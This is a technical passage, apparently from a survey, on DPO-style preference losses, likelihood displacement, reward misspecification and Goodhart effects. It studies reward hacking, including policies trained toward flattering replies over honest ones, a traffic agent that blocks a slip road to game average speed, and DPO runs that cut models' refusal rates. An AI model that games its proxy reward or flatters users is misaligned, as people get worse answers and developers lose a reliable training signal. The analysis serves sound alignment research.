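No training run reaches a probability of exactly zero. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that the final KL divergence clearly depended on β under DPO, IPO and SLiC, even though each preference pair had only one label. A simple model shows how this can happen.

The DPO loss pushes on a pair in proportion to σ(−βg), which shrinks as the gap grows. Assume that g starts at 0, grows in proportion to this push, and initially grows by 1 per unit of training whatever the value of β. (The push also contains a factor β, but optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which roughly cancels it.) Reaching a gap g then takes ½[g + (exp(βg) − 1)/β] units of training, which gives:

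| β | Gap after 10 units | Gap after 100 units | Gap after 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 29 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 79 | 290 |

The gap grows without limit in every row, but a larger β slows the growth sooner. After 10 units, β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 still give similar gaps, so the effect of β depends on the length of training and the learning rate.

Stopping early keeps the model away from the degenerate minima, but it does not produce the penalised optimum for the chosen β. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1 and β = 0.1, so the ideal gap is 10. If training stops at a gap of 2, the gap matches the exact optimum for β = 0.5. Another pair with the same reward difference may have reached a gap of 5, which corresponds to β = 0.2, so no single penalty strength describes both pairs.

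*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes this point more generally. The equations behind DPO, IPO and f-DPO assume a model that can assign any probabilities, but early stopping, weight decay, limited capacity and machine precision restrict the probabilities it can assign. In *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) respond by deriving DPO from Gaussian estimation, which remains valid under such constraints. However, preference labels are binary, so the Gaussian assumption is unrealistic, as *New Desiderata* acknowledges.

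A language model uses the same weights for all responses, so it cannot adjust each pair independently. If it treats 100 similar pairs alike and 80 of their labels point the same way, the pairs act like one pair with a win rate of 80%. The best gap is then (log 4)/β, and β controls the gap as intended. This protection weakens as the model learns to tell the pairs apart, and repeated passes through the data encourage it to do so. The controlled experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar et al. and Hu et al. excluded this effect because they gave each response its own parameter.

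Single labels are also unlikely to explain the early fall in win rates described earlier, which began before training had repeated any comparison.

With a maximum reward of 1, χPO's clipping removes a pair's gradient once the difference inside σ reaches 2, so the loss gives no incentive to widen the gap further. But models that give the rejected response zero probability still have the lowest possible loss, and χPO, unlike IPO, does not penalise them for exceeding the limit. Clipping also takes effect late. At β = 0.1, with the preferred response at a density ratio of 1, the rejected response's ratio must fall to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ before the gradient stops.

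The theoretical guarantee for χPO assumes a bound V on differences in implicit reward, which excludes the degenerate minima. The bound rules out a probability of zero, but with V = 2 and β = 0.01, the rejected response's probability can still fall to e⁻¹⁹⁹ times its value under the reference model.

### How far one probability must move

Although all the valid losses share the same kind of limit, they approach it at very different rates. Take β = 0.01 and ask what it takes for the argument of σ to reach 1, which corresponds to an implied preference of 73%. The link functions of the two responses must then differ by 100. The table gives the density ratio that one response needs if the other stays at 1:

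| Link function | Raising the preferred response | Lowering the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: log t | e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³ | e⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| χPO: t + log t | 96 | about e⁻⁹⁹ |
| Chi-squared alone: t − 1 | 101 | impossible |
| Forward KL: −1/t | impossible | 1/101 |
| Jensen-Shannon: log(2t/(1 + t)) | impossible | about ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Squared log: (log t)/t | impossible | 0.034 |

These values are calculated from the formulas, not measured. For χPO, t + log t must rise from 1 to 101, which it does at t = 96.4. Under forward KL, raising the preferred response's probability cannot bring the argument above 0.01. The squared-log link, which Pipano and colleagues proposed, peaks at 1/e when t = e, so the argument stays below 0.004.

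Over a 200-token preferred response, DPO's factor of e¹⁰⁰ makes each token 65% more likely on average, while χPO's factor of 96 makes each token only 2.3% more likely. Both methods make each token of the rejected response about 39% less likely. Forward KL requires those tokens to become only 2.3% less likely, and the squared-log link 1.7%.

χPO therefore restrains increases in probability but hardly restrains decreases. When t is small, t + log t is almost the same as log t. If training lowers the preferred response's ratio to 0.1 and the rejected one's to 0.01, the links differ by 2.30 under DPO and 2.39 under χPO. Once both responses have become rare, the χPO loss is practically the DPO loss. The chi-squared term then matters mainly for responses that have become more likely, and the loss on this pair does not include them.

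This asymmetry comes from the divergence. The generator of chi-squared plus KL equals ½ at t = 0, so removing a response with reference probability q directly adds only βq/2 to the penalty. The generators of forward KL and the squared-log loss are infinite at t = 0, which is why much smaller decreases in probability satisfy those losses.

χPO does encourage the model to separate a pair by raising the preferred response, because its push on a response grows with the density ratio, while DPO pushes equally hard on both. This advantage depends on the preferred response becoming more likely in the first place, and under DPO-style training its probability often falls.

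## Falling probabilities of preferred responses

Training with DPO and similar losses often makes preferred responses less likely, even though it is meant to make them more likely. The probability of rejected responses falls even more, so the gap between the two grows and the loss still falls. This is probability displacement, called "likelihood displacement" in much of the literature. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define it as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses during a run that lowers the loss.

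Displacement concerns probabilities and over-optimisation concerns quality, so either can happen without the other. If a model replaces one good summary with an equally good paraphrase, the first summary's probability falls but quality doesn't. Quality can also fall while a preferred response's probability rises from 2% to 3%, if the probability of a fabrication that no annotator saw rises from 1% to 40%.

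### Why the loss allows it

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not on how large those probabilities are. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one. At β = 1, with labels softened so that the loss is lowest at an implied preference of 10 to 1, the preferred response must become 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. (The paper prints the second pair as 0.001 and 0.0002, a ratio of only 5.) Both responses become more probable in the first case and less probable in the second. The two probabilities can rise only so far, because they cannot sum to more than 1, but they can fall towards zero together without raising the loss, provided their ratio stays the same.

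This doesn't explain why training would lower the preferred response's probability. If every response had its own adjustable score, a gradient step on one pair would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more probable. But in a language model, all responses share the same weights.

When each response is a single token, its score is the inner product of the hidden embedding h, a vector the network computes from the prompt, and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. To widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected token, gradient descent moves h in the direction w₊ − w₋, the difference between their unembeddings. This changes the score of every other token z in proportion to w_z · (w₊ − w₋), where w_z is that token's unembedding. If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar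 unembeddings, most of what they share cancels, and moving h in the remaining direction may raise a third token's score more than the preferred token's.

An invented case with one-dimensional vectors makes this concrete. Let the unembeddings be −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes", and train the model to prefer "No" over "Never". The difference −1 − (−2) is +1, so training moves h towards "Yes". At β = 1, the result is:

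| Shift in h | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.1% | 46% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.1% | 86% | 0.13 |

Razin and colleagues observed this fall in real models. They used statements that a model answers with one token, to agree or disagree. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

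| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |
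| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mainly to other spellings of the preferred answer, such as "yes" in lower case, which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. When the tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer, which they call catastrophic. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had not had the initial fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to that fine-tuning, to having many training examples or to long responses, but it can occur without any of them.

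For longer responses, the analysis gives a similarity score. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|², and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. The order of the sets by score exactly matched their order by displacement. High-scoring pairs produced severe displacement, while training on low-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so the score partly measures length.

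A few tokens can also make the probability of a whole response fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. If five tokens each become a hundred times less likely, the response becomes ten billion times less likely, even if the probabilities of its other tokens stay the same.

### When the fall does harm

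In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The loss fell, but so did the refusal rate that training was meant to raise, so this is a case of both displacement and over-optimisation.

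Most of these pairs consisted of two refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of two compliant responses had the same effect. Using only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Adding a loss term that raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

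Displacement does more damage when there are fewer acceptable responses for the probability to move to. A request for advice has many good answers, and Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in such settings, since DPO has improved general instruction-following despite it. A maths problem has few correct solutions, so probability that moves away from one of them is more likely to go to an incorrect one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning, and gives displacement as a possible reason.

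Telling the two kinds of displacement apart requires knowing which responses gained probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes measuring the log probabilities of each preferred response and of rephrased and reformatted versions of it. If the rephrased versions gain probability while the original loses it, the displacement is probably harmless.

### Decline that accompanies improvement

Some decline is unavoidable in the usual set-up. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so these responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average of log t over such samples is minus the forward KL divergence, so it is below zero whenever the two models differ. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the preferred responses must therefore lose log probability on average, however training changes the model.

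Even a perfect result can meet the definition of displacement. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the KL optimum raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.76. But in pairs sampled from the reference model, the winner is A 35% of the time, B 34% and C 30%. A wins this often despite being the worst response because it is common and is often paired with another copy of itself. The log density ratios at the optimum are −2.61 for A, −0.61 for B and 1.39 for C, so the average log probability of the winners falls by 0.71.

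Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates for summaries against the square root of the average fall in log probability on held-out preferred responses. Win rates first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, then dropped once the fall passed a threshold. They concluded that falling probabilities are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement in this set-up. The size of the fall is a rough measure of distance from the reference model, so the curve resembles the earlier one for KL divergence and is only weak evidence that lower probabilities cause the decline in quality.

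### A penalty that covers only the data

Pipano and colleagues tried to explain displacement by the choice of divergence. They start from the last section's result that the f-DPO loss is the same when the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under this restricted penalty, a model can move probability to an unseen response without being penalised.

If f has a single lowest point at t = c, with c at most 1, and some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every response in the data, then at any optimum of the restricted problem, the density ratio of each response in the data is at most c. If one of them had a ratio above c, lowering it to c and giving the freed probability to the best unseen response would not reduce the average reward. It would shrink the penalty on the first response, and the unseen response has no penalty, so the original model was not optimal. The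 assumption about rewards is mild, because almost all possible responses are unseen. Asadi and colleagues had proved the KL case earlier.

The lowest point is where f′(t) = 0. For DPO this means log t + 1 = 0, so c = 1/e, or 0.37. For χPO it means t + log t = 0, so c = 0.57. SquaredPO, the squared-log loss that Pipano and colleagues propose, has c = 1. Take a pair in which the preferred response has the same reward as the best unseen one and the rejected response has a reward lower by 1, with β = 0.5. If the pair has little probability to begin with, the restricted optimum gives these density ratios:

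| Loss | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| χPO | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 0.43 |

Pipano and colleagues call a generator displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at 1 or above. They claim only that this condition is necessary, and list the lack of a sufficient one as a limitation. It can't be sufficient, because in the example the preferred response would fall to 0.43 even under SquaredPO if the best unseen reward were 1 higher. In *SquaredPO*, the slides for their conference talk, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues nevertheless infer from c = 1/e that one can expect displacement in DPO.

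### SquaredPO

SquaredPO uses the generator f(t) = ½(log t)². Its link function, (log t)/t, meets the condition at zero, and substituting it gives the loss on a pair:

−log σ( (β/t₊) log t₊ − (β/t₋) log t₋ ).

This is the DPO loss with β replaced by β/t for each response, so the penalty gets stronger as a response's probability falls relative to the reference. At β = 0.01, a response whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value has an effective β of 0.1, and one that has become ten times as likely has an effective β of 0.001. Pipano and colleagues argue that the stronger penalty on a falling preferred response draws it back towards its original probability.

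The loss pushes the preferred response's probability back up strongly when it has fallen further than the rejected one's. Let t be the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward changes by β(1 − log t)/t per unit of log probability, compared with a constant β in DPO. If t is 0.05 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one, the upward push on the preferred response's log probability is more than 90 times as strong as under DPO.

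To measure displacement, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs. They used β = 0.01, a standard value for DPO that they did not tune for SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but their probabilities fell less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. The mean and median log density ratios also fell much further under DPO.

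They then counted how many of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later epoch. They repeated this check with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Fell in the first epoch and kept falling | Llama, DPO | Llama, SquaredPO | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% | 93.72% | 25.56% |
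| Through epoch 3 | 99.74% | 9.38% | 39.99% | 6.24% |
| Through epoch 4 | 99.63% | 4.21% | 35.57% | 1.64% |

SquaredPO broke the downward trend in both settings. The near-universal decline under DPO did not occur with Qwen, where the probabilities of most responses rose at least once by the third epoch. The measure counts only the direction of each change, so even a tiny rise in one epoch excludes a response. SquaredPO may also change the model's behaviour less in general. Its win rate against the reference model stayed near 51% throughout the Llama run, and a model that hardly changes will show little displacement.

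### The lowest point can be moved

These results don't confirm the theory behind SquaredPO, because the lowest point of f is not a property of the loss. Take any generator f and add k(t − 1), where k is a constant. Averaged under the reference model, the added term is

Σ q(y) k (t(y) − 1) = k (Σ p(y) − Σ q(y)) = k (1 − 1) = 0.

Adding k(t − 1) to the generator therefore doesn't change the full divergence for any model. It adds the constant k to the link function, but this cancels within each pair, so the loss doesn't change either. Only the generator's lowest point moves. For t log t, it moves to exp(−1 − k), which can be any positive number. With k = −1, the generator becomes t log t − t + 1, which has its lowest point at 1 and counts as displacement-resistant. But it still gives the DPO loss, under which 99.63% of the falling responses in the Llama run kept falling.

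The same step works in reverse. The generator ½(log t)² + t − 1 yields the SquaredPO loss and has its lowest point at 0.57, like χPO's. Even the claim that the condition is necessary therefore fails when applied to losses, because the same training run satisfies the condition under one generator and violates it under another. The Jensen-Shannon generator in Wang and colleagues' form satisfies both conditions without rewriting, but its link function is close to log t plus a constant when t is small, so its loss is almost the DPO loss once both responses have become rare.

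The theorem is still correct. In the restricted problem, the sum runs only over responses in the data, where k(t − 1) does not average to zero. The extra term penalises or rewards the total probability of those responses, so each k gives a different restricted problem with a different optimum. In the earlier example, k = −1 moves the DPO optimum from ratios of 0.37 and 0.05 to ratios of 1 and 0.14. The preferred response's ratio is 7.4 times the rejected one's in both cases. All these problems lead to the same loss, so the loss does not determine which of their optima training will approach. Asadi and colleagues described the same freedom, which arises because the loss places only one constraint on two probabilities.

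The objection follows from the definitions alone. Pipano and colleagues don't address it in their paper or slides, and there appears to be no published reply. They could fix k by convention, but the choice would be arbitrary. One natural convention, f′(1) = 0, would put the minimum of every strictly convex generator at 1, making all of them displacement-resistant.

The measured difference between DPO and SquaredPO still needs an explanation, which has to come from the differences in f′ between responses, since these are all that the loss depends on. One test is to halve both probabilities in a pair. Suppose the density ratios start at 1 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, and fall to 0.5 and 0.25:

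| Loss | f′(t₊) − f′(t₋) before | After halving both |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| χPO | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| SquaredPO | 1.39 | 4.16 |

A larger difference means a lower loss. The joint fall leaves DPO's loss unchanged, raises χPO's slightly and lowers SquaredPO's. SquaredPO's resistance therefore can't come from a penalty on joint declines. More likely, a limited decline is enough to make the loss very small. At β = 0.01, once the ratios have fallen to 0.005 and 0.0025, the difference inside σ is 13 for SquaredPO, and the pair has almost no further influence on training. For DPO the difference is 0.007, and the pair's influence is nearly as strong as at the start.

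This would fit the Llama run, in which many preferred responses lost probability in the first epoch but few kept falling afterwards. It also implies that the protection depends on β, because a smaller β requires a larger fall before the push fades. Pipano and colleagues trained only at β = 0.01, so their experiments do not test this.

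## Reward errors that more data does not remove

All the losses compared so far train the model on raters' choices. If the raters tend to favour longer or more flattering responses, a reward fitted to a million of their comparisons will also give those responses higher scores.

The error in a fitted reward has two parts. Statistical error is the gap between the fitted reward and the reward that best describes the raters' choices, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Misspecification is the gap between that best-fitting reward and the true reward, and it stays the same however many comparisons are collected.

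### What a penalty can guarantee

The coverage argument for the chi-squared divergence holds for any source of reward error. If ε is the typical error on pairs from the reference model, then with the best β the trained model's reward is at most 2.7 ε√C(π) below that of a policy π, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. With misspecification, ε no longer tends to zero as the data grows. If it levels off at 0.05 and C(π) is 16, the bound never falls below about 0.55, with rewards between 0 and 1. The KL penalty has no such guarantee even without misspecification.

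*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who must choose responses using a reward model with root-mean-square error ε. For any method and any attainable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a true reward, consistent with that error, under which the method falls at least ¼ε√C short of a policy with coverage C or less. In the example, ¼ε√C is 0.05. The chi-squared guarantee is also a constant times ε√C, so another method could improve only the constant.

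Misspecification also changes how to set β. In the theory for statistical error, the recommended β falls as the data grow, because ε falls. If misspecification stops ε from falling further, a developer who keeps lowering β eventually makes the guarantee worse, because the over-optimisation term grows as 1/β.

These guarantees are weakest where the raters' bias concerns common responses. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem, and the reference model gives an honest and a flattering reply with probability 0.5 each. The honest reply has a true reward of 1 and the flattering one 0, but the raters' choices imply that the flattering reply is better by 1. The exact optima for the raters' reward are:

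| Penalty | Flattering reply | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 50% | 0.50 |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 88% | 0.12 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.5 | 81% | 0.19 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Chi-squared plus KL, β = 0.5 | 74% | 0.26 |
| Chi-squared plus KL, β = 0.25 | 91% | 0.09 |

When the proxy reward favours flattery, training makes the answers worse under every penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability at the KL optimum depends only on the proxy reward. The same is true of any f-divergence with a convex generator, because the link function rises with the density ratio. The penalty for always giving the flattering reply is even smaller under chi-squared (0.5β) than under KL (0.69β).

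### Heavy-tailed errors

The divergences differ most when the reward errors are on rare responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is very large under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−cx) for every positive c, as it does for a power law. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

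If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. Raising the total probability of all responses that score above a threshold s to c/s gives such a policy when c and s are large enough. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/s) log(1/P), where P is the probability of exceeding s under the reference model. For a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of s, so the KL divergence goes to zero as s increases.

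Suppose a response with proxy reward s has a reference probability of 1/s³, and training raises its probability to 1,000/s. The average proxy reward then rises by about 1,000 in every row:

| Proxy reward s | Reference probability | Probability after training | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 2.4 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 0.034 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
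| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

The more extreme the response, the smaller the KL divergence and the larger the chi-squared divergence.

If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy barely raises it. For example, if the true reward is normally distributed under the reference model, a policy can raise its average by at most √(2 KL) standard deviations, which is 0.26 at a KL divergence of 0.034. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward stays where it began. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

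Two standard inequalities, both of which appear in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), explain the difference between the divergences. The KL inequality limits the gain in a reward only if the average of exp(λ × reward) under the reference model is finite for some positive λ, and for a heavy-tailed reward it is infinite. The chi-squared inequality needs only a finite standard deviation. It follows from Cauchy-Schwarz:

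Σ p(y) r̂(y) − Σ q(y) r̂(y) = Σ q(y) (t(y) − 1) (r̂(y) − average) ≤ √(2χ²) · SD(r̂).

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, SD(r̂) is its standard deviation under the reference model, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The inequality also holds for the true reward with its sign reversed, so no policy can lower the true reward by more than √(2χ²) standard deviations, however wrong the proxy is. In the flattery example, the true reward falls by exactly this amount.

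Chi-squared divergence also fails to limit the gain if the reward's tail is heavy enough. If the reference probability in the table were s to the power −1.5, the same gain of 1,000 would have a chi-squared divergence of 500 at s = 10⁶ but only 0.5 at s = 10¹². A reward with such a tail has infinite variance, so the inequality puts no limit on the gain.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study this problem using Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. They assume that the probability of a reward beyond x is at most a constant times exp(−(x/K)^θ). Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, though not as heavy as power laws. Under this assumption, the gain in proxy reward is at most of the order of (D + constant)^(1/θ), where D is a Rényi divergence of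 any order above 1.

A cap on the order-2 divergence is equivalent to a cap on chi-squared. But a penalty proportional to the order-2 divergence would be much weaker, because the logarithm reduces the penalty of 5 × 10¹¹ in the table to 28. The theorem rules out unlimited inflation of the proxy reward, but a policy it allows may still have a lower true reward than the reference model.

### Tails of real reward models

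Whether the heavy-tailed case matters depends on how the rewards from actual reward models are distributed. Kwa and colleagues tested two models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

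Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for ordinary text, and its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that writes it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.4 and gains 0.026 in reward. A policy with the same KL divergence could gain far more by writing only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of ordinary responses. The search therefore found no way to inflate the score substantially without a large KL divergence, but it covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and only two reward models.

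The KL penalty should work when tails are light. If the error is independent of the true reward and the tails of both fall faster than any exponential, the factor exp(reward/β) in the KL optimum splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. The optimum then reweights the true reward as if there were no error, so lowering β always raises the expected true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that it then grows without limit as β falls, provided the true reward has no upper bound.

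Yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors depend on the true reward, and they show with an example that light tails are then not enough. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre responses. The average true reward of the highest-scoring responses approaches 1 and goes no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the noisy responses the better ones reach a high score more often.)

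If only responses with a true reward between −3 and −2 have noisy scores, the limit in this example falls to −2, well below the starting average of 0. The error is still light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, and the KL optimum at small β also ends up at −2.

### A bound for correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces assumptions about tails and independence with the single assumption that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference model.

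Let z be the true reward and ẑ the proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference model. The difference ẑ − ρz averages zero there and has variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². For a policy p with coverage coefficient C, Cauchy-Schwarz gives

Σ p(y) (ẑ − ρz) = Σ q(y) (t(y) − 1) (ẑ − ρz) ≤ √(C − 1) · √(1 − ρ²).

Write G for the policy's gain in true reward and Ĝ for its gain in proxy reward, both in standard deviations. The left-hand side is Ĝ − ρG, so

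G ≥ [Ĝ − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1))] / ρ.

C − 1 is twice the chi-squared divergence. The true reward therefore improves whenever the gain in proxy reward exceeds a term that grows with the square root of that divergence.

In the example of fluent fabrications, where 0.1% of the reference model's responses score 2 but deserve −2, the correlation is 0.915. For the KL optima, the bound converted back to units of reward gives:

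| | Coverage coefficient | Proxy gain | True gain | Lower bound on true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.3 | 35 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| β = 0.2 | 342 | 1.46 | −0.87 | −0.90 |

The bound turns negative between β = 0.3 and β = 0.2, as the true gain does. It does not reveal the earlier decline in true gain, because it can only rule out ending below the reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues call that worse outcome "reward hacking".

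**Low correlation.** The proxy gain Ĝ is at most √(C − 1), again by Cauchy-Schwarz. The bound is positive only if Ĝ exceeds a certain share of this maximum: 14% at a correlation of 0.99, 44% at 0.9, 87% at 0.5 and 99.5% at 0.1. When the correlation is low, the bound therefore guarantees an improvement only for a policy whose proxy gain is close to the largest possible for its value of C.

On a single prompt, if β is large enough that every response keeps some probability, the plain chi-squared optimum has t − 1 proportional to ẑ. Its proxy gain then equals the maximum, and its true gain is exactly ρ√(C − 1). Any positive correlation ρ therefore yields some improvement under a strong chi-squared penalty, though a low correlation yields little.

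With many prompts this can fail, because the correlation across the dataset may come from easy prompts, where responses score well on both rewards. A policy cannot choose its prompts, so it cannot raise its rewards by favouring the easy ones. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

**Unknown correlation.** Measuring ρ requires true rewards for a sample of the reference model's responses. In the fabrication example, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no fabrication. If it contains none, the measured correlation is 1, and the bound subtracts nothing from the proxy gain at any β. A larger sample doesn't help if the people who supply the "true" rewards share the raters' taste for flattery, because it still measures agreement with that taste.

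### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments, with five random seeds and a range of penalty strengths for each. In the language-model test, PPO trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The other four environments were simulators with hand-made proxies. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. A policy trained on the proxy stopped a car on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving fast but blocked the cars behind it.

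The table gives the median true reward at each method's best penalty strength. In the four simulators, the penalty covers both the situations the policy reaches and the actions it takes there.

| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
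| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below its starting point. The choice of divergence mattered much less than having a penalty, except in the gridworld. For the language model, the gap between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the standard deviation across KL seeds, which was 0.27 (against 0.07 for chi-squared). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the median win rate against the reference model was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. One KL run fell to 11.9%.

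Chi-squared was easier to tune than KL. Across nine penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100, chi-squared beat the reference model at five, and KL did so at two.

However, the language-model comparison may not be between chi-squared and the usual KL penalty. For each sampled response, Laidlaw and colleagues added λ(t + 1/t − 2) to the loss for chi-squared and λ(log t + 1/t − 1) for KL, where λ sets the strength. These terms average to the right divergences, but their gradients do not average to the gradients of those divergences, even allowing for a factor of 2 in chi-squared. Over the model's own responses, the gradient of log t averages to zero, and the gradient of 1/t averages to that of the forward KL divergence. Unless the code corrects for this, the KL runs effectively used forward KL, which does little to discourage rare responses, and the chi-squared runs used chi-squared plus forward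 KL.

In the simulators, the choice of what to penalise could matter more than the choice of divergence. Penalising only actions left the glucose controller slightly worse than its reference policy under both divergences, because small changes in insulin doses add up to large changes in glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in general. The choice of what to penalise makes no difference when a model answers a single prompt, but it would matter for agents that act over many steps in an environment with its own dynamics.

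### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also apply a chi-squared penalty without training, when choosing among sampled responses. Best-of-N sampling, the usual way to choose, makes no response more than N times as likely as before, so the coverage coefficient is at most N and the coverage argument limits the reward error to about √N · ε. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall against a policy π is at most of the order of

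R · C(π) · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε

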